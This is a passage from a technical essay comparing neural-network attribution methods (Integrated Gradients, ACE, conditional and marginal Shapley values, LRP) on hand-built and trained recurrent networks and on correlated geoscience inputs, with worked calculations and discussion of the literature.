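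Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found a different problem with the path in image classifiers. They split the path at the point where the output has completed 90% of its change. For Inception-v3, averaged over 2,500 photographs, this point came 28% of the way along. The flat remainder contributed about 2.5 times as much to the heatmap as the steep part, measured by the overall size of the scores. This is possible because the contributions of individual pixels can be large but cancel out when added together. Heatmaps from the steep part alone did better in tests that blank out pixels in order of their scores.

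Their remedy would not help with network B. Keeping only the steep part of the path reduces each score from 0.333 to 0.3 and leaves the third input's score equal to the first's, because the third input gets its credit where the output is changing. Their other advice, to plot the output and the gradients along the path, is more useful here because it would show that the third input matters in the middle of the path and not at the end.

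Moving the baseline also exposes the redundancy. From a baseline of (1, 0, 0), network B's output is already 1, and the second and third inputs score zero. *Greedy PIG* (2023) proves that when any function depends on a group of inputs only through their maximum, those inputs all score equally from a baseline of zeros, and once one of them is in the baseline, the others score zero. The paper's procedure reruns IG after each selection, with the selected inputs in the baseline, so that copies of one input don't fill all the top places.

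### ACE with and without its approximation

The exact ACE of each input of network A is almost zero. Forcing one input to +1 still leaves the other two at −1 in half of the sequences, and together they outweigh it. The mean output is therefore very close to 0.5 for every forced value between −1 and +1.

The second-order formula gives a different answer because it puts the other two inputs at their mean, 0, where they have no vote and the forced input decides alone. The two variances and two covariances of the unforced inputs are all 1, so the formula becomes

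$$\mathbb E[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] \approx \sigma(10\alpha) + \tfrac12\cdot 4\cdot 100\,\sigma''(10\alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is 0.991. Its average from −1 to +1 is 0.5, which leaves an ACE of 0.491 for an input whose true average effect is 0.00002. The curvature term is meant to correct for the spread of the data, but at $\alpha = 1$ it subtracts only 0.009. Elsewhere it overshoots. At $\alpha = -0.13$, for example, the formula gives a mean output of about 19.5, although the network's output cannot exceed 1. Whether the polynomial in the full method captures these spikes depends on how the values of $\alpha$ are spaced.

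An error of this kind could explain the implausibly high ACE of the GRU's second input, though that is a guess.

For network B the formula is undefined, because $g$ has a corner at the mean, 0. (Using the slope to the left of the corner gives an ACE of 0.75, and using the slope to the right gives 1.5.) The exact ACE is 0.375, and it comes entirely from class 0. Forcing one input of (−1, −1, −1) to +1 sets the latch and changes the output from 0 to 1, whereas class-1 sequences have an output of 1 whatever the forced value. So ACE, too, depends on combinations that never occur, such as (1, −1, −1). The ACE drops to 0.25 if the average to subtract is taken over only the two values that do occur, −1 and +1, instead of the whole range between them.

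### Could the GRU be latching?

Network B suggests one way the GRU's third input could score 0.20 on the IG heatmap and still change no predictions. In real sequences, the first two steps might settle the hidden state, so that the third input arrives too late to change the prediction. Along the path from the baseline, the state would be unsettled and the third input would have an effect. The GRU's three IG scores also fit this account, as they add up to 0.99, close to network B's total of 1 and far from network A's 0.5.

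But network B doesn't reproduce the rest of the result. Its three inputs score equally, unlike the GRU's, and the exact ACE of its third input is clearly positive, while the published ACE heatmap shows zero. Network B also latches in only one direction. In class 0 the state is still 0 at the third step, so any noise value above 0.5 at that step flips the decision. Overwriting the third input would change about 3,100 decisions per million if 0.2 is the noise's standard deviation, and about 66,000 if it is the variance. None of the GRU's decisions changed. The GRU would need some way to ignore the third input in both classes, and latching is at best an unproven explanation of its behavior.

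A few measurements on the trained GRU would settle this. Overwriting the first and second inputs together would show whether the GRU can fall back on the third. Varying the third input, both in real sequences and at points along the IG path, would show whether the hidden state after that step changes. If the GRU latches, the hidden state should barely change in the real sequences but change clearly along the path. If the gradient for the third input is near zero along the whole path, the IG score of 0.20 was miscalculated.

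### A copy that the function ignores

In both networks the third input can affect the output, even if it doesn't at (1, 1, 1). Other functions ignore an input altogether. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a simple example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal chance and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. IG gives $x_2$ an attribution of exactly zero from any baseline.

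Shapley values may give $x_2$ a nonzero score. Like the Shapley–Shubik method, they average each input's contribution over every order, but here an input starts out unknown instead of at a baseline. This requires a value for the output when only some inputs are known. One option is the conditional expectation, the mean output over the examples that match the known inputs. With nothing known, the mean output is ½. If $x_2 = 1$ is known, then $x_1$ must be 1 too, and the mean output is 1. So $x_2$ contributes ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Its Shapley value is ¼, half of the total shared among the inputs.

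The other option is the marginal expectation, the same forced mean that ACE uses. Forcing $x_2$ leaves the mean output at ½, so $x_2$ gets zero. (Other authors call the conditional version observational or on-manifold, and the marginal version interventional or off-manifold.)

In this example, no scores can satisfy the dummy property, equal scoring of redundant inputs, and completeness all at once. Under the dummy property, which Sundararajan and Najmi require, $x_2$ must score zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes an axiom under which redundant inputs should typically score the same once they become identical. If $x_1$ also scores zero, the total is zero, but completeness requires it to be ½.

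IG gives zero to a copy that the network ignores, so if the GRU's score of 0.20 for the third input is accurate, the GRU's output responds to that input somewhere along the path.

### True to the model or true to the data

People disagree about which kind of Shapley value to use because they disagree about what an explanation should describe. Janzing and colleagues say that it should describe the algorithm. They separate the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the program. Real features may cause one another in complicated ways, but the numbers are simply the causes of the output, and anyone can change one without changing the others. Janzing and colleagues think an explanation should show the effect of such a change, which the marginal expectation gives without any knowledge of how the real features are related. The popular software package SHAP defines its scores by conditional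 expectations but in practice approximates them by marginal ones. They argue that the marginal expectations are correct and that SHAP's definition is wrong.

Their experiments support this less than their argument does. They used linear models and took the correct score of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this score than conditional ones did. But the marginal definition produces exactly this score for a linear model, so someone who prefers the conditional definition would not accept it as correct.

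Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values mainly because these values violate the dummy property. If a lender must not use a certain feature and its model ignores it, a conditional score could still suggest that the model discriminates. They found that in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten inputs, the seven unused inputs got non-zero scores. They also show that the scores can depend on trivial details of the data. When no two patients have exactly the same value for any input, knowing one input identifies the patient, so whichever input comes first gets all the credit. Every input then gets the same score when averaged over all orders, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Smoothing helps, but it is unclear how much to apply.

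Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, take the other side. Marginal values require outputs for combinations of inputs that never occur, and a network's behaviour there is an accident of training. Conditional values use only realistic inputs, so two models that agree on the data get the same explanation. Networks A and B illustrate this. Each of their inputs has a conditional Shapley value of about ⅙, and so would each input of a network that read only $x_1$ and gave the same outputs on the data. Frye and colleagues count this as a strength, since the three networks make the same decisions. For Janzing and colleagues it would be a failure, because one of the three ignores two of its inputs. (Marginal values give ½, 0 and 0 for that network, but still ⅙ for every input of A and B, as symmetry requires.)

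Their most telling case concerns sex discrimination. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. A company could therefore use marginal scores to hide a bias that its model still has through other features. The zero correctly shows that the function no longer responds to the entry for sex, but it doesn't show that other entries reveal a person's sex.

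They also tested both kinds of value on artificial outliers. In normal cases, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of one hidden value. In outliers, the first five were noisy readings of its opposite. The model detected every outlier, and an explanation counted as wrong unless those five inputs scored highest. Marginal values were wrong in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with the most noise, while conditional values were wrong far less often. However, this test defined the correct explanation by how the outliers were made. Detecting every outlier doesn't prove that the model used those five inputs, so marginal values could fail the test and still describe the model correctly.

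Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision. The researchers trained a model on loan data and moved each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal values, because for some applicants the conditional values were high for features with little or no influence on the model. A biologist, however, wants to learn about the genes themselves. In a test with real measurements of 1,000 genes and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of them, conditional values recovered more of the 40. The model was sparse, and sparse models tend to pick one gene from a correlated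 group and drop the rest.

Chen and colleagues then found that changing the model had the same effect. With an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, marginal values recovered more of the true genes than they did with the sparse model. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours. So someone who wants redundant inputs to share the credit can change either the model or the explanation method.

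Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to know whether the GRU uses its third input. A conditional score would not help, because it would credit the third input even if the GRU ignored it. But a marginal score is not a full answer either, because it mixes the network's behaviour on real sequences with its behaviour on impossible ones, as the ACE of network B does.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both have serious faults, because conditional values need an additional model of how the inputs are related and marginal values rely on unfamiliar inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes the division itself and calls conditional values true to both the model and the data, though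 it prefers marginal values in court and conditional values in a hospital. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens the dummy property, so that an input must score zero only if neither the model nor the probability of the data depends on it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls marginal values the natural choice for finding faults in a model.

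## LSTMs built by hand, where the right answer is known

The GRU experiment left its question open because the GRU's weights came from training and nobody published them. Hao avoided both problems by setting every weight of four LSTMs by hand. These networks solve their tasks perfectly and were not trained on any data, so correlated training data can't explain a wrong heatmap. Hao tested five methods on all four networks. Only gradient times input and IG fully matched the expected heatmaps, and only on the easiest task.

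The other methods were occlusion, the plain input gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. Where a gate multiplies a signal, Hao's version gives the whole share to the signal and none to the gate.

| Network | Task | What the hidden units store | Expected heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
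| Counter | Does the string have more a's than b's? | The a's minus the b's | Equal sizes, opposite signs for a and b |
| Pair counter | Does the string contain ab, bc, cd or dc, gaps allowed? | Seven counts | Non-zero only for letters in such a pair |
| Automaton | Same as the pair counter | The automaton's state and the last letter | Same as the pair counter |
| Bracket stack | Which closing bracket comes next? | The unclosed brackets and their number | Highest score for the last unclosed bracket |

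### One string, step by step

Four units of the pair counter record how often each letter has occurred. The other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter, and each has an input gate that opens only if a suitable earlier letter has occurred. For b the gate is

$$i_5 = \sigma(100\,h_1 - 50), \qquad h_1 = \tanh(c_1),$$

where $c_1$ is the count of a's in steps of 0.60. On the string acb, the a raises $c_1$ to 0.60 and $h_1$ to 0.54. The c raises its own count but completes no pair. When the b arrives, the gate is at $\sigma(4)$, or 0.98, so the pair count rises to 0.59 and the score for "true" is $\tanh(0.59) = 0.53$. This exceeds the fixed score for "false", which is about 0.3. The a and the b decide the answer, and the c should score zero.

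Hao's paper shows the heatmaps as colours, but its published weights are enough to calculate the numbers:

| Score for "true" on acb | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Input gradient | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.24 | 0 | 0.31 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.49 | 0 | 0.04 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The input gradient scores the irrelevant c higher than the a. The network receives each letter as four numbers, with a 1 in the letter's own position and 0 in the others, and Hao sums the scores of all four. The score at the second step therefore includes the effect of adding a small amount of a or b to the c, and either would raise the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes these contributions because the absent letters have the value 0.

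LRP misses the a because the a acts only by opening a gate. IG finds both letters but splits the credit very unevenly. The gate stays almost shut for about the first 88% of the path from the baseline. By then the b's own signal has nearly reached its final size, so IG attributes most of the rise in the output to the a.

When the input contains a second a, as in aacb, either a can open the gate. Gradient times input gives both a's zero and occlusion gives them less than 0.01 each, while IG gives each about 0.13 and the b 0.27. This network has the same redundancy as the adding and latching networks, although it was never trained on data. Hao counts the zeros as failures because he expects both a's to score, but removing just one a does leave the output almost unchanged.

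### Zeros that come from the arithmetic

In the counting network, each a adds 0.46 to a single counter, each b subtracts 0.46, and the score for "true" is the tanh of the total. On aaabb, IG gives 0.43 to each a and −0.43 to each b. The input gradient gives every letter zero because the gradients for the a entry and the b entry are nonzero but opposite, and they cancel when Hao adds them. All five methods give zeros for the "false" score, since that score is constant. Explaining the difference between the two scores would avoid these blank heatmaps.

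LRP fails in a different way. After the first four letters of aabbb, the counter is back at zero and contributes nothing to the next value, so LRP gives the whole score to the last b and none to those four letters. Hao tested this by making the gates, $\sigma(m)$, less extreme than in the original network, where $m = 50$. At $m = 7$ the network still classified every test string correctly, and LRP gave the balanced beginnings no score in 22% of strings. At $m = 12$ it did so in 99.8%.

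The bracket network has the most extreme weights. The unit for the top of the stack is the tanh of at least 50 times its input signal, and Hao reports that all three gradient methods give zeros everywhere. Saturation explains the zeros for the input gradient and gradient times input, but it can't fully explain them for IG. When the correct answer is a round bracket, that answer scores 0.76 at the string and 0 at the baseline, so by completeness the IG scores can't all be zero. The zeros must come from a sum over points too widely spaced, as in network A. If the stack has room for four brackets, a single opening bracket produces nearly all of its effect in the first 0.4% of the path.

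The same problem undermines one of Hao's general conclusions. Hao computed heatmaps for the string accb while increasing the weight $u$ on the pair counter's inputs. At $u = 8$, gradient times input was zero everywhere. IG still gave non-zero scores, but its heatmaps differed visibly between $u = 8$, 16 and 64, although the three networks behave almost identically on real strings. Hao took this as evidence that IG violates the spirit of implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same heatmap.

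But the exact scores barely differ. The inputs reach the rest of the network only after multiplication by $u$, so a larger $u$ produces the same changes earlier on the path, followed by a longer flat stretch. The published weights give about 0.50 for the a and 0.26 for the b at all three values. At $u = 64$ nearly everything happens in the first twentieth of the path, so the visible differences, too, must be errors of the sum. (At the other end of Hao's range, $u = 0.6$, the printed score for "true" is 0.151, which is below the score for "false". That network gets accb wrong.)

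### When a blank is not neutral

The automaton gives the same answers as the pair counter on every string, but its heatmaps are very different. At each step it clears its memory and writes a new state, which depends on the previous state only through the input gates. Those gates are saturated, so no gradient passes back through them, and LRP assigns no relevance to gates. Both gradient scores and LRP therefore highlight only the last letter.

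In the pair counter, blanking a letter with zeros is the same as deleting it. In the automaton, a blank resets the network to its starting state, so everything before it is lost. On aacb, blanking the c leaves only the b, and the answer changes to "false". The c therefore gets the same score as the b, 0.64. This score correctly reflects the effect of blanking the c, but the heatmap wrongly marks the c as important, since deleting it would leave the answer unchanged.

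IG starts from blanks too, and Hao found no obvious pattern in its heatmaps for the automaton. The weights suggest this is because, for the first 62% of the path, the hidden state is too weak to switch the gates, so the network processes each letter as if it were the first in the string. The gates for all later steps then switch at almost the same point, and IG measures the gradients of this abrupt change. The resulting credit reveals little about how the automaton processes complete letters.

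To compare the methods numerically, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter from each of 100 random strings until none of the four pairs remained. Deletion always leaves a valid string here, so the test avoids the usual problem of unfamiliar inputs.

| Share of the string deleted | Pair counter | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Input gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
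| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

IG comes close to the best possible result on one network and is hardly better than chance on the other. No method does well on every network, because only LRP reliably finds the matching bracket in the bracket network, and LRP fails on the automaton. LRP's scores for the other unclosed brackets shrink with depth in the stack, as the weights do.

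### Whether the expected heatmap is the right one

Even when every weight is known, what the heatmap should look like is open to dispute. On aaabb, occlusion gives 0.43 to each a and −0.30 to each b, because tanh is flatter further from zero. Hao expected equal sizes, but the unequal values correctly measure the effect of removing one letter. LRP assigns no relevance to the first four letters of aabbb, which is defensible because the counter is back where it started after them. However, LRP credits all five letters of bbbaa, which contains the same letters and gets the same output. A reader who wants the heatmap to describe the function should reject this difference, while someone interested in the order of the computation might accept it.

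*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the correct scores by interventions on the input. By that standard, the automaton's c would deserve its credit if the intervention replaces it with a blank, but none if the intervention deletes it. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found a similar conflict on artificial time series. Tests that altered the input often favoured the heatmaps of one class, while comparison with the designed features favoured those of the other. The paper also notes that a model may respond to a change point at the edge of a designed feature. A heatmap that marks the whole feature is then less accurate than one that marks only the edge.

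A stronger objection to Hao's study is that trained LSTMs may not have such extreme weights. The LRP result at $m = 7$ supports this, because the network could solve the task with far less saturation than Hao gave it. But Hao cites evidence that trained LSTMs naturally learn to count in their memory cells, so the counters at least are realistic. Most methods also did better on the counters than on the other networks.

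Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, defend building networks by hand. They trained an image classifier on artificial pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the class. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a ground truth based on the design of the pictures would have been wrong. They then built a 17-layer network by hand that counts pixels of given colours. To imitate a trained network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, they added channels that disturb the output whenever an unplanned colour appears, and found that replacement tests became unreliable. They claim only that such a network can show that a method is not reliable for every network of its kind, and passing the test does not prove that the method works on other networks.

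### Arithmetic in trained LSTMs

Trained networks can be small enough that the right heatmap is nearly known. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence of random numbers. They trained 50 networks for each task, and all had a mean squared error below 0.0001. A good heatmap should give nearly all the credit to the two marked numbers, and for subtraction the second number's score should fall as that number rises.

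| Method | Addition: share of credit on the two numbers | Subtraction: share of credit on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation of second score with second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | −0.69 |
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 99.95% | 99.3% | −0.99 |
| LRP, gate gets a proportional share | 18.1% | 15.0% | −0.08 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.50 |

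Contextual decomposition uses linear approximations to split the hidden state into a part due to one input and a part due to the rest. Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make these approximations inaccurate. They attribute occlusion's errors to unfamiliar inputs, since the networks had always seen two marked numbers. The ranges of the numbers may explain why occlusion had trouble only with subtraction. The numbers to be subtracted all lay between 0.5 and 1, so replacing even an irrelevant one with zero could disturb the network. The numbers to be added lay between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, which puts zero in the middle.

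Gradient times input does far better here than on Hao's automaton, but the task favours it. For the function $n_a - n_b$, it gives exactly $n_a$ and $-n_b$. A network that must compute a sum or difference accurately can't have an output that stays flat as the numbers change. Hao's tasks only require the network to output a class, which it can do even when saturated.

LRP's neglect of gates also works on arithmetic but not in general. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, trained an LSTM to predict the reward in a simple game where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The LSTM used the moneybag to open the input gate of a coin counter. LRP gave the moneybag no credit, just as it gave none to the a in acb. Versions that give the gate a share of the credit detected the moneybag but failed at arithmetic. The right rule thus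 depends on whether the network stores information in its signals or its gates, which readers usually hope to learn from the heatmap. The rule that ignores gates also did worse at arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells, perhaps because the gates then stored some of the numbers.

### Tests from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Hao's study on newer recurrent networks, or on state-space models, which also carry a hidden state from step to step. The nearest work on state-space models is *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and B., 2026), which explains image classifiers relative to a reference input. Its scores add up to the change in output almost exactly, but Kakati and B. warn that this doesn't make a score equal to the effect of an intervention. They tested trained classifiers on photographs, for which nobody knows the correct scores.

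*FlyHack* (2026) comes closer to a known answer. It takes a model of vision whose wiring follows a map of real nerve connections, and replaces each of 604 connections in turn to measure its effect. IG scored the connections instead of the inputs, from a baseline matched to the kind of replacement. The test identified the 20 most influential connections for each of 20 combinations of model and behaviour, or 400 in all. IG ranked 127 of these outside its top 40 for the combination, while a simpler first-order gradient method missed 72. A matched baseline therefore doesn't guarantee that IG will agree with the measured effects, partly because IG changes all the connections together along its path while the test changes one at a time.

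## Equally accurate networks that give different heatmaps

Hao set the weights of his LSTMs by hand. When a network is trained on redundant inputs, its final weights depend partly on its random starting weights. A heatmap can therefore describe one network correctly and still differ a lot from the heatmap of another network that predicts just as well.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose two inputs always have the same value $x$, and the target is also $x$. A linear network computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which equals $(w_1+w_2)x$. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give perfect predictions, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4).

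Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Here the loss and its slopes are

$$L = \tfrac12 (w_1+w_2-1)^2\,\mathbb E[x^2], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (w_1+w_2-1)\,\mathbb E[x^2].$$

The two slopes are equal, so every step adds the same amount to both weights and their difference never changes. Training that starts at (0.3, −0.1), where the difference is 0.4, must end at (0.7, 0.3), the only pair with that difference and a sum of 1. If the mean of $x^2$ is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the first step leads to (0.38, −0.02) and the second to (0.444, 0.044).

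| Starting weights | Final weights, and scores at (1, 1) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0 |
| (0.9, −0.9) | (1.4, −0.4) | 0 |

At (1, 1), the input gradient, gradient times input and IG from a baseline of zeros all give the final weights as scores. Each heatmap describes its network accurately. For example, setting the first input to zero in the second network lowers the output by 0.7. But nothing in the data favours the first input over the second, so the gap between 0.7 and 0.3 comes entirely from the random starting weights.

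The heatmaps vary more when the starting weights are larger. If both weights are initially drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the final score of the first input has mean ½ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt2$. With $s = 0.1$, the score's standard deviation is only 0.07. With $s = 1$, about 48% of the networks give one of the inputs a negative score, although both inputs are perfect copies of the target.

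Using momentum or Adam doesn't remove the difference between the two weights, because both still receive identical gradients at every step. Weight decay gradually removes it by penalising large weights, which leaves both near ½. The elastic net that Chen and colleagues used spreads credit for a similar reason. The equal scores then come from the penalty, since the data contain no evidence for an equal split over an unequal one.

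### Inputs that are nearly equal

In most real data, correlated inputs are not exact copies. If two inputs have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the target is their average, the correct weights are (0.5, 0.5). A network with weights (0.7, 0.3) has a mean squared error of $0.04\,(2-2\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.99$ this is 0.0008, and the network explains 99.9% of the variation in the target, so few people would keep training it.

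Gradient descent would eventually correct the weights, but slowly. The error in their sum shrinks at a rate proportional to $1+\rho$, and the error in their difference at a rate proportional to $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.1, the error in the sum halves about every 3 steps and the error in the difference about every 693 steps. Training that stops once the predictions are good therefore leaves much of the random initial difference between the weights in place. More data and longer training should make the heatmaps of different networks more alike, except where inputs are exactly equal.

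### Artificial sea temperatures with known scores

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in much larger networks. Their inputs were artificial maps of sea-surface temperature on a grid of 18 by 32 cells, 460 of which are ocean. They drew the maps from a normal distribution whose correlations matched those of real monthly temperature anomalies, so neighbouring cells tend to have similar values and some distant regions also vary together.

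The target is a sum with one term per cell:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{460} C_i(x_i).$$

Each $C_i$ is a random piecewise linear function. Cell $i$ affects the target only through $C_i(x_i)$, so that is its correct score. This design, from an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, gives a nonlinear target for which the correct scores are known.

To strengthen the correlations, they repeatedly mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, using weights from 0.1 up to 0.9. If this procedure is applied as printed, its effect compounds, so two cells that start uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.10 in the first dataset, 0.94 in the sixth and 0.9996 in the ninth. Each of the nine levels also had its own random target function, so the target changed along with the correlation.

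For each level and each of four training set sizes, from 1,000 maps to a million, they trained ten networks with six hidden layers that differed only in their random start. They explained all 360 networks with gradient times input and with SHAP. They left out IG because it had done almost exactly as well as gradient times input on the earlier benchmark. They measured agreement between a heatmap and the correct scores, or between the heatmaps of two networks, as the correlation across cells.

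With 1,000 training maps, the average agreement with the correct scores did not fall as the inputs became more correlated, and at first it rose. Krell and colleagues suspect that stronger correlation makes the maps simpler and the task easier to learn. But the spread in agreement also grew, sharply from the sixth dataset on. Those datasets had more poor heatmaps than the weakly correlated ones, even though their average agreement was better. The spread in agreement between the ten networks grew in much the same way.

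Agreement rose with more training data, and with a million maps it was close to perfect at every level of correlation. The calculation for nearly equal inputs predicts this, since a large enough dataset makes it possible to distinguish cells that sometimes differ. Researchers who work with real climate records rarely have a million examples.

### Whether the networks or the methods vary

When a heatmap differs from the correct scores, it may misrepresent the network, or the network may have learned a function other than the one that generated the target. Krell and colleagues argue that the second explanation accounts for most of the spread.

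Their main evidence comes from two replacement tests. One overwrites 50 random cells with zero, records the change in output, and repeats this 30 times to see whether the changes match the summed scores of the overwritten cells. The other overwrites a single cell at a time with five different values. As correlation increased, the results of both tests improved slightly at first and then stayed roughly level. They should have worsened if correlation made the heatmaps less accurate descriptions of the networks. The scores also spread over more cells, as one would expect if the networks used several nearly identical inputs instead of relying on one.

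This is good evidence that the heatmaps describe what the networks compute, including on input maps that could never occur. Zeroing 50 cells in a strongly correlated map produces one of these impossible maps, and gradient times input also uses zero as its baseline. The test and the heatmap can therefore match on behaviour that no real map would reveal. The network with weights (1.4, −0.4) would pass both tests perfectly, but its heatmap would badly mislead anyone who wanted to learn about the data.

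Krell and colleagues also found that the more the ten networks agreed, the closer they were to the correct scores. They suggest training several networks and treating disagreement between their heatmaps as a warning. That seems sensible to me, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the heatmaps are correct. If every network starts with tiny weights, all of them end near (0.5, 0.5) when the inputs are equal, even if the target was computed from the first input alone.

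### Scoring patches instead of cells

In the two-input example, adding the two scores gives 1 for every random start. Krell and colleagues applied this idea to square patches of up to 8 by 8 cells, both by running SHAP on whole patches and by running it on single cells and adding up the scores. SHAP needed 10,000 evaluations per heatmap before its results were stable, so they used only four of the ten networks.

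Heatmaps agreed substantially better with the correct scores when compared over 2 by 2 patches instead of single cells, and the improvement tended to be largest in the strongly correlated datasets. Most of the disagreement between single cells was therefore about which of several neighbouring cells was important.

The two ways of scoring patches gave nearly identical results. This is weak evidence that correlation had not made SHAP inaccurate, though Krell and colleagues count it as further support. If a function adds up separate contributions, the two ways must agree, however correlated the inputs are. They can differ when inputs interact. In the latching network from earlier, with a baseline of zeros, each of the three inputs has a Shapley value of ⅓ at (1, 1, 1), so the first two add up to ⅔. If those two are treated as a single patch, the patch and the third input get ½ each, because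 either can set the latch alone. The near-identical results mainly suggest that the trained networks, like their target, had little interaction between neighbouring cells.

Results can depend much more on the grouping in other networks. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (2023), an earlier paper from some of the same researchers, examined FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts coastal fog. The explanations of FogNet's predictions changed greatly with the choice of groups, and relying on one grouping was misleading. The paper recommends comparing several groupings, which it treats as ways to answer different questions about the model.

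Patches also reduce the heatmap's detail. If the grid covers the whole globe, each cell spans 10 degrees of latitude and about 11 of longitude, so a 2 by 2 patch spans about 20 by 22 degrees. Scores within a patch can also cancel. If a network responds to the temperature difference between two neighbouring cells, their scores might be 5 and −5, and the patch would score zero although both cells matter. Square patches also cannot group distant regions that vary together.

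Better agreement on large patches doesn't prove that the heatmap has become more informative, because part of the improvement is automatic. If one patch covered the entire map, its score would be the total change in output from the baseline, which is about right for any accurate network.

### What carries over to time steps

Krell and colleagues used fully connected networks, in which every cell has its own weights, so the two-input argument doesn't transfer directly to the shared weights of a recurrent network. A linear recurrent unit that reads two equal inputs shows what remains of it. After two steps its state is

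$$h_2 = w\,x_2 + u\,w\,x_1 = w(1+u)\,x.$$

The unit predicts $x$ perfectly whenever $w(1+u) = 1$. At the input (1, 1), the first input's score is $uw$ and the second's is $w$. With $w = 0.5$ and $u = 1$ the scores are equal, while $w = 0.8$ and $u = 0.25$ give 0.2 and 0.8. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves $w^2 - (1+u)^2$ unchanged, so the final scores again depend on the starting weights. Training from $w = 0.3$ and $u = -0.1$ ends with scores of about 0.16 and 0.84, while training from $w = -0.1$ and $u = 0.3$ ends with about 0.32 and 0.68.

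Shared weights rule out some heatmaps. For three equal inputs, the scores are $wu^2$, $wu$ and $w$, and no perfectly fitted unit of this kind can give the middle input the highest score. A GRU is less restricted because its gates can change the factor from step to step.

The GRU experiment is therefore weaker evidence about GRUs in general than it may seem. In a linear model of two inputs as correlated as the GRU's, gradient descent would learn the sum of the weights 11 or 51 times as fast as their difference, depending on how the published noise figure is read. Another random start might have produced an equally accurate GRU that relied on the third input, and retraining it ten times to check would have taken little compute.

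One can also form patches in time by adding up the scores of neighbouring steps. The total of the GRU's first three IG scores would probably vary less between retrained GRUs than the third score alone. This is a guess, because Krell and colleagues tested only maps.

### Directions that the data never take

When two inputs are always equal, no example shows what happens if one rises and the other falls. DNA data have a similar gap. Networks usually receive each A, C, G or T in the same form as Hao's letters, with one 1 and three 0s. The four numbers at each position therefore always add up to 1, and no example shows what happens if that sum changes.

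Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that one-hot encoding leaves part of the gradient unconstrained, because the four inputs at each position sum to 1 in every real sequence. Adding $c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$ for one position to a network's output therefore changes no prediction, in training or in testing. But it raises all four entries of the gradient at that position by $c$, which can be any number.

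Their correction removes this part. The direction that the data never take is $n = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, and subtracting the gradient's component along it gives

$$G^{\text{corrected}} = G - (G\cdot n)\,n = G - \mu\,(1,1,1,1),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the four entries. If the gradient is (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3), the mean is 0.5 and the corrected gradient is (0.4, 0, −0.2, −0.2). The differences between entries stay the same, so the estimated effect of replacing an A with a C is still a fall of 0.4. With gradient times input, the score of an A drops from 0.9 to 0.4.

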